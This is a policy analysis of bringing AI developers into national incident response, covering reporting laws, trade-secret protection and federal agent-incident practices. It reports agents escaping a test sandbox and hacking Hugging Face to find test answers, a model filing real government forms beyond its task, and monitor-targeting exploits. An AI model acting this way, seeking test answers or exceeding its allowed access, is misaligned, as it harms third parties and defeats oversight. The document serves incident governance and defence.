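# Bringing AI developers into national AI incident response while protecting trade secrets

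## What governments need from AI developers in an incident, and what developers keep secret

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their newest systems often work as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision by writing and running code, browsing websites and filling in forms. When such a system causes serious harm, or comes close to it, public authorities want to know what happened, whether it is still going on and who else is at risk. The company that built the system holds most of the evidence and has reasons, some better than others, to keep much of it secret.

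Cybersecurity has long had procedures for handling incidents, and AI is catching up. In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to bring AI into existing incident-response practice. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. NIST contributed through its AI testing centre, formerly CAISI and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the new name follows an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

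### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The best-documented AI incident so far involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out of that environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and, without instructions from any human, broke into the company's systems to look for them.

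Accounts of the incident give slightly different dates because they count from different events. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the first recovered action on July 9, on a system outside Hugging Face. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and the company cut them off on July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in and that it had informed law enforcement. The company had reconstructed the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack.

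According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI did not yet know of its own part in the attack when it contacted Hugging Face to ask about it on July 16. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials found in the investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

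Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI has since published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, have published a 91-page review at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes both documents.

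The four days between July 16 and July 20 matter most for government. The police had a victim's report and the victim had a detailed log, but nobody could identify the system responsible. The one company with the missing records had not connected them to the attack, so a duty to report would have produced nothing at that point. Governments will miss cases like this one if they only ask developers to pass on what they know.

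TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing between July and October 2026, and that about half of them reached an outside party. The article's author, who co-founded a security company, puts the true number of cases at over 80 by his own tally.

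### Sharing, reporting and responding

Officials and companies often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, though the terms describe different activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the clearest attempt to distinguish them.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. No particular event has to trigger it. For example, a developer might brief an agency on a worrying new capability before anything has gone wrong. The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

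An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It normally goes one way, from company to authority, within a set period, and usually because a law requires it. What companies must report therefore depends on how the law defines a qualifying event. New York's law adopts California's definition, while the EU's AI Act has a different one.

The Forum uses "incident response" to mean only containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams do most of this work, with outside help in serious cases. The federal guidance of October 2026 uses a broader definition that also includes preparation and detection. The broader definition suits governments better because they must arrange much of the help they can offer before an incident occurs.

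Mixing these up causes practical problems. The Forum argues that companies will say less in voluntary briefings if those briefings can trigger a legal duty to report. Requiring a finished analysis of causes by the reporting deadline produces reports that are early and wrong. A reporting mandate also doesn't by itself give the receiving agency staff who can act on the reports.

These are fair points, but the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are the companies that a reporting duty would bind, which matters when weighing the brief's recommendation to leave less serious events to voluntary channels. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the research institute GovAI has recommended expanding reporting regimes to cover near misses.

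### Control incidents, cybersecurity incidents and near misses

In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or the information on it. The October guidance adds a category, the "super intelligence control incident" (control incident for short), in which the AI system is the source of the problem. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight.

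That definition depends mostly on the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. Suppose an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent that reads the page obeys them, which is known as prompt injection. Under the guidance, the agent's actions count as instructed, so they are not considered the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction makes sense for a developer trying to learn why its model misbehaved, but it makes less sense for victims, for whom it leaves a blind spot, according to the TechRadar article.

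Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents can overlap. Hugging Face suffered a cybersecurity incident. OpenAI had a control incident because its agents had got past their limits, and it also had a cybersecurity incident once they attacked its internal network. An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 was only a control incident. In Hoefer's account, a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised, so an agency watching only for intrusions would have had nothing to detect.

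Before this guidance, NIST slides had proposed a broader split between attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The second group includes cases where people misuse a model that works as designed, which the control-incident definition leaves out.

A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A plausible example is an agent that tries to reach the internet but is blocked. If it gets through, the event may already be a control incident, even if it affects nobody outside the company, because the definition requires broken controls but not harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" depends mainly on harm that has actually occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection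 of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm. An escape from a test environment can therefore be an incident under one definition and not be covered by another at all.

### What only the developer holds

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST gathered more than 400 participants from government, industry and research to discuss AI incidents. The participants stressed that responders need to see into deployed systems, know who is responsible for what, and get usable evidence. For a frontier model, six things matter most, and the developer has either the only copy of each or sole control over it.

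| What the developer holds | What it gives a responder | In the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs: actions, messages, tool use and written reasoning | The order of events and what the agents were after | Hugging Face could trace actions on its own servers; the agents' reasoning sat with OpenAI |
| Model versions, including weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and earlier checkpoints | Which model acted, and which related models might do the same | The main actor was an unreleased research model that outsiders had no way to recognise |
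| Access to the model | A chance to rerun the episode and test a proposed fix | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, so a rerun needs its cooperation |
| The evaluation set-up | The task the agents had and the limits on it | A test of hacking skill, without direct internet access |
| The safeguards in force | Whether a protection failed or was never switched on | OpenAI had left off the filters that its public products carry, in order to measure full capability |
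| The ability to suspend the system | An end to the activity at its source | Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13; OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19 |

The last row matters because a victim can secure its own systems, but only the operator can stop the agents. Hugging Face did its part quickly, but stopping the agents took six more days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they worked on OpenAI's own internal networks from July 13 to July 19.

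The safeguards row matters because the remedy depends on whether a filter failed or the developer had removed it for a test. A failed filter may expose every customer who uses it, while a removed one means the problem lies in how the company runs tests. An outsider cannot tell which happened by looking at the attack, because the behaviour is the same in both cases.

Investigators need some non-technical information. Sidhu and colleagues list records of design changes, documented safeguards, oversight structures and the channels staff use to raise concerns with their superiors, since these can show whether a management decision contributed to the incident. Under the federal guidance, which concentrates on technical evidence, developers should preserve weights, checkpoints, network logs and the actions a system rejected, and keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter without detection.

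Developers do not hold all the relevant information, though. A company affected by an agent's actions has its own audit logs, which the agent did not write, and the TechRadar article sensibly advises checking the agent's account of its actions against these logs. Victims and bystanders also notice problems that monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

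Responders may also need developers to give them access to models that safety filters won't block, though they may not expect to. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because a log full of attack commands looks much like an attack. It switched to an openly available model on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access. A government response team would presumably have the same problem, so it would be better to arrange an exemption before an emergency.

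### What counts as a trade secret

The US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information in any form as a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

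The EU's equivalent, Directive 2016/943, sets three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the circles that normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The two tests are similar, but "commercial value" is broad under the Directive's recitals. It covers information whose unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, or its ability to compete.

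No office registers or examines trade secrets, so when a company marks a document "trade secret," often nobody tests that claim until there is a dispute.

Neither law entitles a company to refuse a lawful government demand. Both apply to people who wrongfully acquire, use or disclose a secret. The US Act does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by government bodies, and the Directive leaves in place rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to authorities in the public interest. The trade-secret label matters more once the agency has the material, particularly for whether public-records law allows it to withhold the material from others who ask for it.

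### Four reasons for secrecy

"Confidential" can mean at least four different things in an incident, and trade-secret law was written for only one of them.

Model weights are the clearest example of a secret with commercial value, because a competitor with a copy could run the model without having paid to train it. Weights and unpublished training methods easily meet both legal definitions of a trade secret if the company tightly restricts access to them. A company that has released a model's weights for anyone to download has given up its trade secret claim to those weights, though it may still keep secret how it trained them.

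A second reason for secrecy is that publication could help attackers. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its models had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It did not name the product then, and said it was working with the vendor on a fix. Burges Salmon's *Cyber Incidents And Inside Information* (2026) explains that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority accepts similar reasoning from listed companies, which may in some cases delay telling the market about a weakness in their systems if disclosure would expose them to threats. Trade-secret law is a poor fit for this concern because publishing a flaw endangers everyone who runs the software, even if the information has no commercial value. That danger is a reason not to tell the public, but a much weaker reason not to tell an agency that can warn other users, provided the agency can keep the details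 safe.

Personal data raises a different problem because the privacy interest belongs to users rather than the developer. The logs of a widely used chatbot contain what its users typed, which may include details of their health, their finances or their employer's affairs. Privacy and data-protection law governs this personal data. A large collection of conversations might also qualify as a trade secret, but that would protect only the company's investment. Removing names helps only partly, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that privacy concerns remain even when companies use pseudonyms or aggregate the data. Data-protection rules also conflict with the federal guidance, because they push companies to keep less data while investigators want complete logs. The National Law Review article advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident.

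Developers also keep information secret because they fear liability or embarrassment. In its account of the breach, OpenAI says that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognize the significance of this. Many companies would hesitate to publish such a fact because, as Hoefer notes, a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026) also warns that Congress may compare documents given to CISA or to state attorneys general with later testimony, and that Congress generally does not consider itself bound by common-law privileges.

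Trade-secret law does not ordinarily cover this last kind of secret, because a fact such as the date a manager read a warning is of no use to a competitor. But knowledge of what does not work can also have commercial value, as US trade-secret law recognises. A detailed account of why a safeguard failed might save a rival months of research while also showing negligence. The Directive's broad reading of commercial value gives a company some room to argue that damage to its business is enough, although the value must still come from the secrecy. To deal with the risk of liability, lawyers usually rely on legal privilege instead. The National Law Review article suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that privilege may protect the findings.

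A single log file can raise all four concerns. It may reveal how the company designs its tests, describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, contain someone's password and show when the first alert went unanswered. These concerns also last for different lengths of time. The flaw stops being dangerous once users have installed the fix, perhaps within weeks, while the test design may stay valuable for as long as the company uses it. If an agency accepts one "trade secret" label for the whole file, it will keep some parts secret for too long and may protect others on grounds that a court would reject.

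## Agreeing roles and access before an incident

In an emergency, officials and a developer can lose hours on questions that have little to do with the AI system, such as whom to call, who may shut it down and on what terms the company will hand over its logs. They can settle most of these beforehand, in roughly this order:

1. Each side names a contact who answers at any hour, and a deputy.
2. They agree who may order containment, which can mean stopping an agent, suspending a model or cutting its access to outside systems.
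3. The agency lists the records and the kinds of model access it may ask for.
4. Both sides sign confidentiality terms covering everything on that list.
5. The agency vets the staff who will see company secrets, and the company puts forward people who can get security clearances.
6. They choose a secure place where reviewers can examine material that should not leave the company.
7. They rehearse the plan.
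8. They revise it after every exercise and incident, and whenever the company starts work on a much more capable model.

The United States has pieces of such a plan in several federal documents, and all of them are voluntary for developers.

### The federal practices of October 2026

The most detailed piece is the ten key practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on October 16. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the practices apply particularly to unreleased agents running with reduced safeguards. The practices cover the developer's side of the plan much more fully than the government's.

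Preparation starts before a training run or test. The company gives each agent only the access its task requires, uses machines that it can discard afterwards, and sends any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway to a short list of permitted destinations. It builds a fast way to stop agents and watches closely for any way an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. Staff need a severity scale, regular drills and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Independent auditors check the controls, and a run begins only if senior leaders accept the risk. The agencies advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

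For detection, companies define each agent's limits and monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. They also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. They should test their own monitors by attacking them, because a model's output could contain an exploit aimed at the monitor reading it. TechRadar objects that the list of monitored layers omits accounts and access tokens, which a deployed agent uses to work in other companies' systems. This omission matters to anyone investigating from the victim's side.

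After an incident, the practices call for the company to preserve the weights, the checkpoints and the environment in which the agents ran. Its tamper-resistant logs should be complete enough to reconstruct each agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning, and agents must not be able to interfere with the logs. In the root-cause analysis, humans verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family could share the failed model's faults. Investigators also look for similar agents that took part or exploited the same vulnerability. Meanwhile, the company shuts down the affected runs, pauses similar agents, revokes any credentials the agents obtained and removes any backdoors.

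According to the National Law Review article, before resuming, the company must rebuild from versions it has verified, fix or report the flaws the agents used, and confirm that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work. It must also show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. It records the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and writes an after-action report. Incidents during training need extra care, because a careless fix could reinforce the bad behaviour or teach the model to hide it better.

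The last three practices cover informing others about an incident. The company notifies anyone whose systems the agents compromised and gives their responders timelines and transcripts. It first meets its legal duties, including any cybersecurity report it owes to CISA, and can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should explain what the agents did without permission and why, which an ordinary breach report might leave out. Finally, the company discloses the incident publicly, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

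Companies cannot be fined for ignoring these recommendations, and the document says it is not legal or compliance guidance. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless expect it to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give it some force in court. They also note that it does not address legal privilege, so a company that writes the recommended after-action report cannot be sure who may later obtain it.

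### Whom to call and who can stop the system

The government's side of the plan needs a single point of contact for developers. At present, a US developer might reasonably call CISA about an intrusion, CAISSI or the NSA about a control incident, and the FBI about a crime. If a bank were affected, the developer might also call the Treasury. One office there coordinates incident responses for the financial sector, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents. Whatever form that process takes, having one duty officer take the call and alert the other agencies would spare the company from working out which of them is responsible.

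The government also needs to be able to call the companies. When Hugging Face reported its breach, an official with an after-hours phone number for every frontier developer could have sent each one the relevant addresses and times and asked it to search its records. OpenAI might still have missed the connection, but it would have had a specific reason to look four days earlier.

It is harder to agree on who can order a system shut down. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the US government used an export-control order in the summer of 2026 to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Customers who depended on the models had no warning and no published process for regaining access. The government may have had good reasons to act, but a plan that named the deciding official, the legal authority and the evidence required would have made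 the decision easier to understand and challenge.

Stopping an agent can also be technically difficult. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent has access to several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The company may also have to revoke the agent's credentials. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, told the workshop's audience to write a containment decision tree in advance, showing what they can isolate without breaking essential services and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that cannot see how far an incident extends may instead suspend far more than it needs to.

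A reasonable default would let the developer stop its own agents immediately, without asking anyone, provided it preserves the evidence. The agency could request containment through the duty contact at any time. To issue a binding order, it would need to cite a law that gives it that power, since a voluntary plan cannot.

### Model access under EO 14409 and the CAISI agreements

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, sets out the main federal terms for access to models before release. The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

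Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days. This access comes before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so it can come well before public release. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, and the protection, use and nondisclosure of intellectual property. Under the order's terms, these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or pre-approval scheme.

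Those requirements address different ways a secret can leak. Nondisclosure terms bind officials who see the material, and use terms should stop them from using it for another purpose, such as helping a rival contractor. Cybersecurity rules protect against outside thieves, while insider-risk rules cover people who abuse legitimate access. The order leaves the details to the framework, so a developer cannot tell from the order alone who may copy a file or when the government must delete it.

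CAISSI has separate agreements with developers, made under its former name, CAISI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements. According to the article, the agreements cover every major US frontier lab, though its list does not include Meta. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, sometimes on model versions with reduced safeguards. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the agreements also allow testing after release, and that experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

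These arrangements give officials useful experience with a company's models, but their purpose is evaluation. A 30-day window before release does not help with an incident that occurs months earlier in training, and OpenAI might never have submitted the research model behind the Hugging Face breach for evaluation. An incident plan therefore needs its own access clause. It could require the company to preserve the exact version involved, let named investigators query it within a set number of hours, and supply the original test environment so they can try to repeat the event. Participants in the NIST workshop cautioned that a model may still behave differently on a second run.

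### Terms, people and a place to work

For each type of record listed, the confidentiality terms should state who may read it, for what purpose, whether other agencies may have it and when the agency must delete its copy. For example, model weights might never leave the company's control, while the agency could keep a copy of the agent logs with personal data removed. The terms should also say how the agency will warn the company if someone requests the records under FOIA, the federal public-records law, and remind staff that the Trade Secrets Act can make unauthorised disclosure a crime.

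Companies and the government both need vetted people. Because the government's benchmarking is classified, a company may need cleared employees to learn how its own model scored. The government has to recruit from a small pool. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, so many qualified reviewers will have worked for a firm they might investigate, or for its rival. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was CAISI's director for four days before White House concerns about his Anthropic ties forced him out, even though he had given up his equity in the company. Agreeing clear rules on recusal and shareholdings before hiring anyone would handle such conflicts better than dismissing people afterwards.

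The people must also stay in place long enough to build trust. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November Associated Press story reposted by HeadTopics, says the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), also from the Associated Press, says officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This may give the centre more influence, as some observers hope, but a company signing terms with the Commerce Department should ask whether the White House may see its material too.

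Where reviewers work affects both secrecy and independence. If they work on the developer's premises, the model weights stay there, but the company controls the machines and can see what the reviewers look at. A government facility gives reviewers more freedom, but it creates another copy of the weights to protect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. For most incidents, a sealed environment at the company seems the better compromise, with an access log that the agency also holds. Investigators who suspect that the company has altered evidence will need an independent copy.

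### Criticism of the secret framework

EO 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that they met the August 1 deadline but that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unreleased on September 10. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the policy under FOIA and sued for it. The government then produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the disclosure as very partial.

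De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and keep some test methods classified. But she objects that developers cannot tell from public documents which capabilities bring a model under review, when the 30-day period starts, what happens when it ends or how to appeal. Around 100 organisations had early access when she wrote in August, with no published criteria for choosing them. She points out that the government has long published technical thresholds for encryption and hardware under export-control law while keeping its own assessment methods secret.

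The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, while a coalition from left and right called for publication. A small developer cannot prepare staff or records for a process it has not seen. The contents of a cyber test may need protection, since a hostile state could use them to learn what the NSA looks for. Hiding a standard nondisclosure agreement or the rules for deleting files is much harder to justify. Publishing those would help every developer prepare and have little downside for the government.

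The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to keep the tests classified but open them to outside checks. Federally funded research centres would assess the standards, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each partner does.

### Rehearsals and CISA's playbook

CISA ran the federal government's first AI incident exercise with industry on June 13, 2024. Microsoft hosted it in Northern Virginia through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's programme for planning with companies. It was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) says that more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies spent four hours working through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

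Scale AI hosted a second exercise in San Francisco that autumn, with a scenario aimed at financial services, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* reports that AI companies and critical-infrastructure operators used the exercise to test a draft playbook. CISA wanted the two exercises to show how participants would handle an incident that developed in stages, what information they could share and where their plans fell short.

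CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on January 14, 2025. It asks companies to voluntarily report what happened, how they discovered it, the AI system and weakness involved, technical traces of the attacker, the effect on operations and any fixes they have tried. This list suits an attack on an AI system better than a control incident, where the most useful evidence may be the task the developer set, the agent's reasoning and the safeguards it had turned off.

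It is unclear whether companies still use the playbook. CISA's page on the exercises still describes it as a future product, and ExecutiveGov does not include it among the frameworks behind the October 2026 practices. It is safest to treat the playbook as a useful template for cybersecurity incidents and to check with CISA before relying on its contact routes.

A new exercise should include an AI agent that acts without anyone's instruction. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argue for emergency protocols for events in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. The Hugging Face breach would make a realistic scenario. Participants would have to find the operator, stop the agents and obtain the logs under the terms they had signed. If a dispute over a nondisclosure agreement delayed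 them, they would discover the problem before a real incident.

NIST's plans could inform revisions. MeriTalk reports that the agency intends to update its main incident-response guide for AI and set up a community of practitioners to exchange lessons, possibly through further exercises.

### When US law makes joint planning public

Planning with several companies at once can trigger the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to obtain collective advice. Such a committee normally needs a charter and a balanced membership, and must announce its meetings, hold them in public, and make its papers available. An agency can close part of a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but it must give its reasons in writing.

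Much incident work falls outside the Act. An agency can generally negotiate with one developer about that developer's own systems, and federal rules exclude groups from the Act if they meet only to exchange facts or to hear individual views. An emergency call among responders should usually fall outside it too. The Act becomes a problem when several developers meet regularly with officials to agree on recommendations for a national response plan. Companies would discuss their weak points at those meetings, in front of competitors and possibly the public.

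In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which let critical infrastructure operators and government agencies plan together in private. The department used its power under the Homeland Security Act to exempt the council from the 1972 Federal Advisory Committee Act. It ended CIPAC in March 2025. Press reports in January 2026 described a planned successor called ANCHOR, whose final form was not yet settled.

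The Department of Homeland Security can fill the gap without a new law. The power it used for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) still allows the Secretary to exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act if the department publishes the committee's purpose and membership. A small AI incident-planning group set up this way could discuss vulnerabilities in private while its membership remained public. The group should include cloud providers and likely victims as well as the largest developers, or the plan will reflect the interests of the companies whose models cause the incidents.

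The Super Intelligence Force might have another route. The 1972 law lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt his office's committees for national-security reasons, and the current director, Jay Clayton, leads the task force. However, it is doubtful that this exemption would cover a White House body. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported in December that the task force had already met AI company representatives. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and those teams would be natural contacts for an incident plan.

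### National security cases

Some of this preparation could go into a filing that developers make before deployment. Alejandro Ortega's 2025 paper *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that the law require a "national security case" for each frontier system. This resembles the safety case used in industries such as nuclear power, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under Ortega's proposal, developers would also have to notify an agency of later incidents, and the agency would help revise their safety and security procedures.

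Responders gain a baseline to compare an incident against. For example, a company might claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, or that a particular filter will stop such an attack. If an incident contradicts the claim, investigators know which test or safeguard to examine first. Their staff will also have already read about the system, which could save days.

Timing is the main weakness. The agent incidents that developers disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026 happened during training or testing, so a case filed just before deployment would have come too late. Moving the deadline to the start of high-risk internal testing would cover more incidents, but developers would have to file while they still knew little about what the model could do, and update the case as they learned more.

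A candid filing would also show attackers where the safeguards are weakest, and it would carry the same liability risk as a candid incident report. An agency with $10 million a year could not examine long filings from every developer in depth. If it accepted them unread, the public might wrongly assume that it had approved the models. Making the filing compulsory would probably take an act of Congress, and developers would fear that the requirement was turning into a licence.

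A shorter version seems worth trying. Before a high-risk test or release, the developer would file a few pages naming the model version, its most dangerous known capabilities, the safeguards in place, the location of the logs and the person who can stop it. The agency would acknowledge the filing without approving it. This would give up much of the scrutiny Ortega wants, but the government would already have the facts responders need first when an incident begins.

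## Setting the duty to report

Voluntary plans work only when a developer chooses to call. A legal duty removes that choice, and whoever drafts it must decide which events count, who must report them, which body receives the reports and how quickly they must arrive. This is how the main laws stood on those points in December 2026:

| Law | Event that triggers a report | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
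|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Office of Emergency Services; if danger is imminent, a suitable police or public-safety agency | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from January 2027) | Essentially the same as California's | Frontier developers, as each law defines them | New York: a new office in the Department of Financial Services; Illinois: state authorities | 72 hours |
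| EU, AI Act, Article 55 (in force since August 2025) | Serious incident | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules (in force since November 2025) | Cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or worse | Network operators in China | Provincial internet regulator for most operators; sector authority and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

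The California deadlines come from the statute as published by Counsel Stack, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives those for New York and Illinois. The EU deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. China's rules are ordinary cybersecurity law, so they apply whether or not an AI system caused the incident.

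### Which events count

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

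"Catastrophic risk" is a high threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident sets no numerical threshold. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

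With a narrow trigger, the agency gets few enough reports to read each one properly, and a company's lawyers can usually tell whether an event qualifies. But California's version may produce no reports at all. Fischer and Presta observe that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the three state laws. Having no reports would conflict with the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy.

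The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes much further. It would cover credible attempts to steal model weights and cases where a model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. It would also cover some capabilities, such as a model's ability to speed up serious cyberattacks, help people build weapons of mass destruction or automate AI research. Officials could learn about a danger before anyone got hurt. But a capability such as finding software flaws improves gradually, so there is no obvious date when it becomes reportable, and a developer could argue about the date for weeks.

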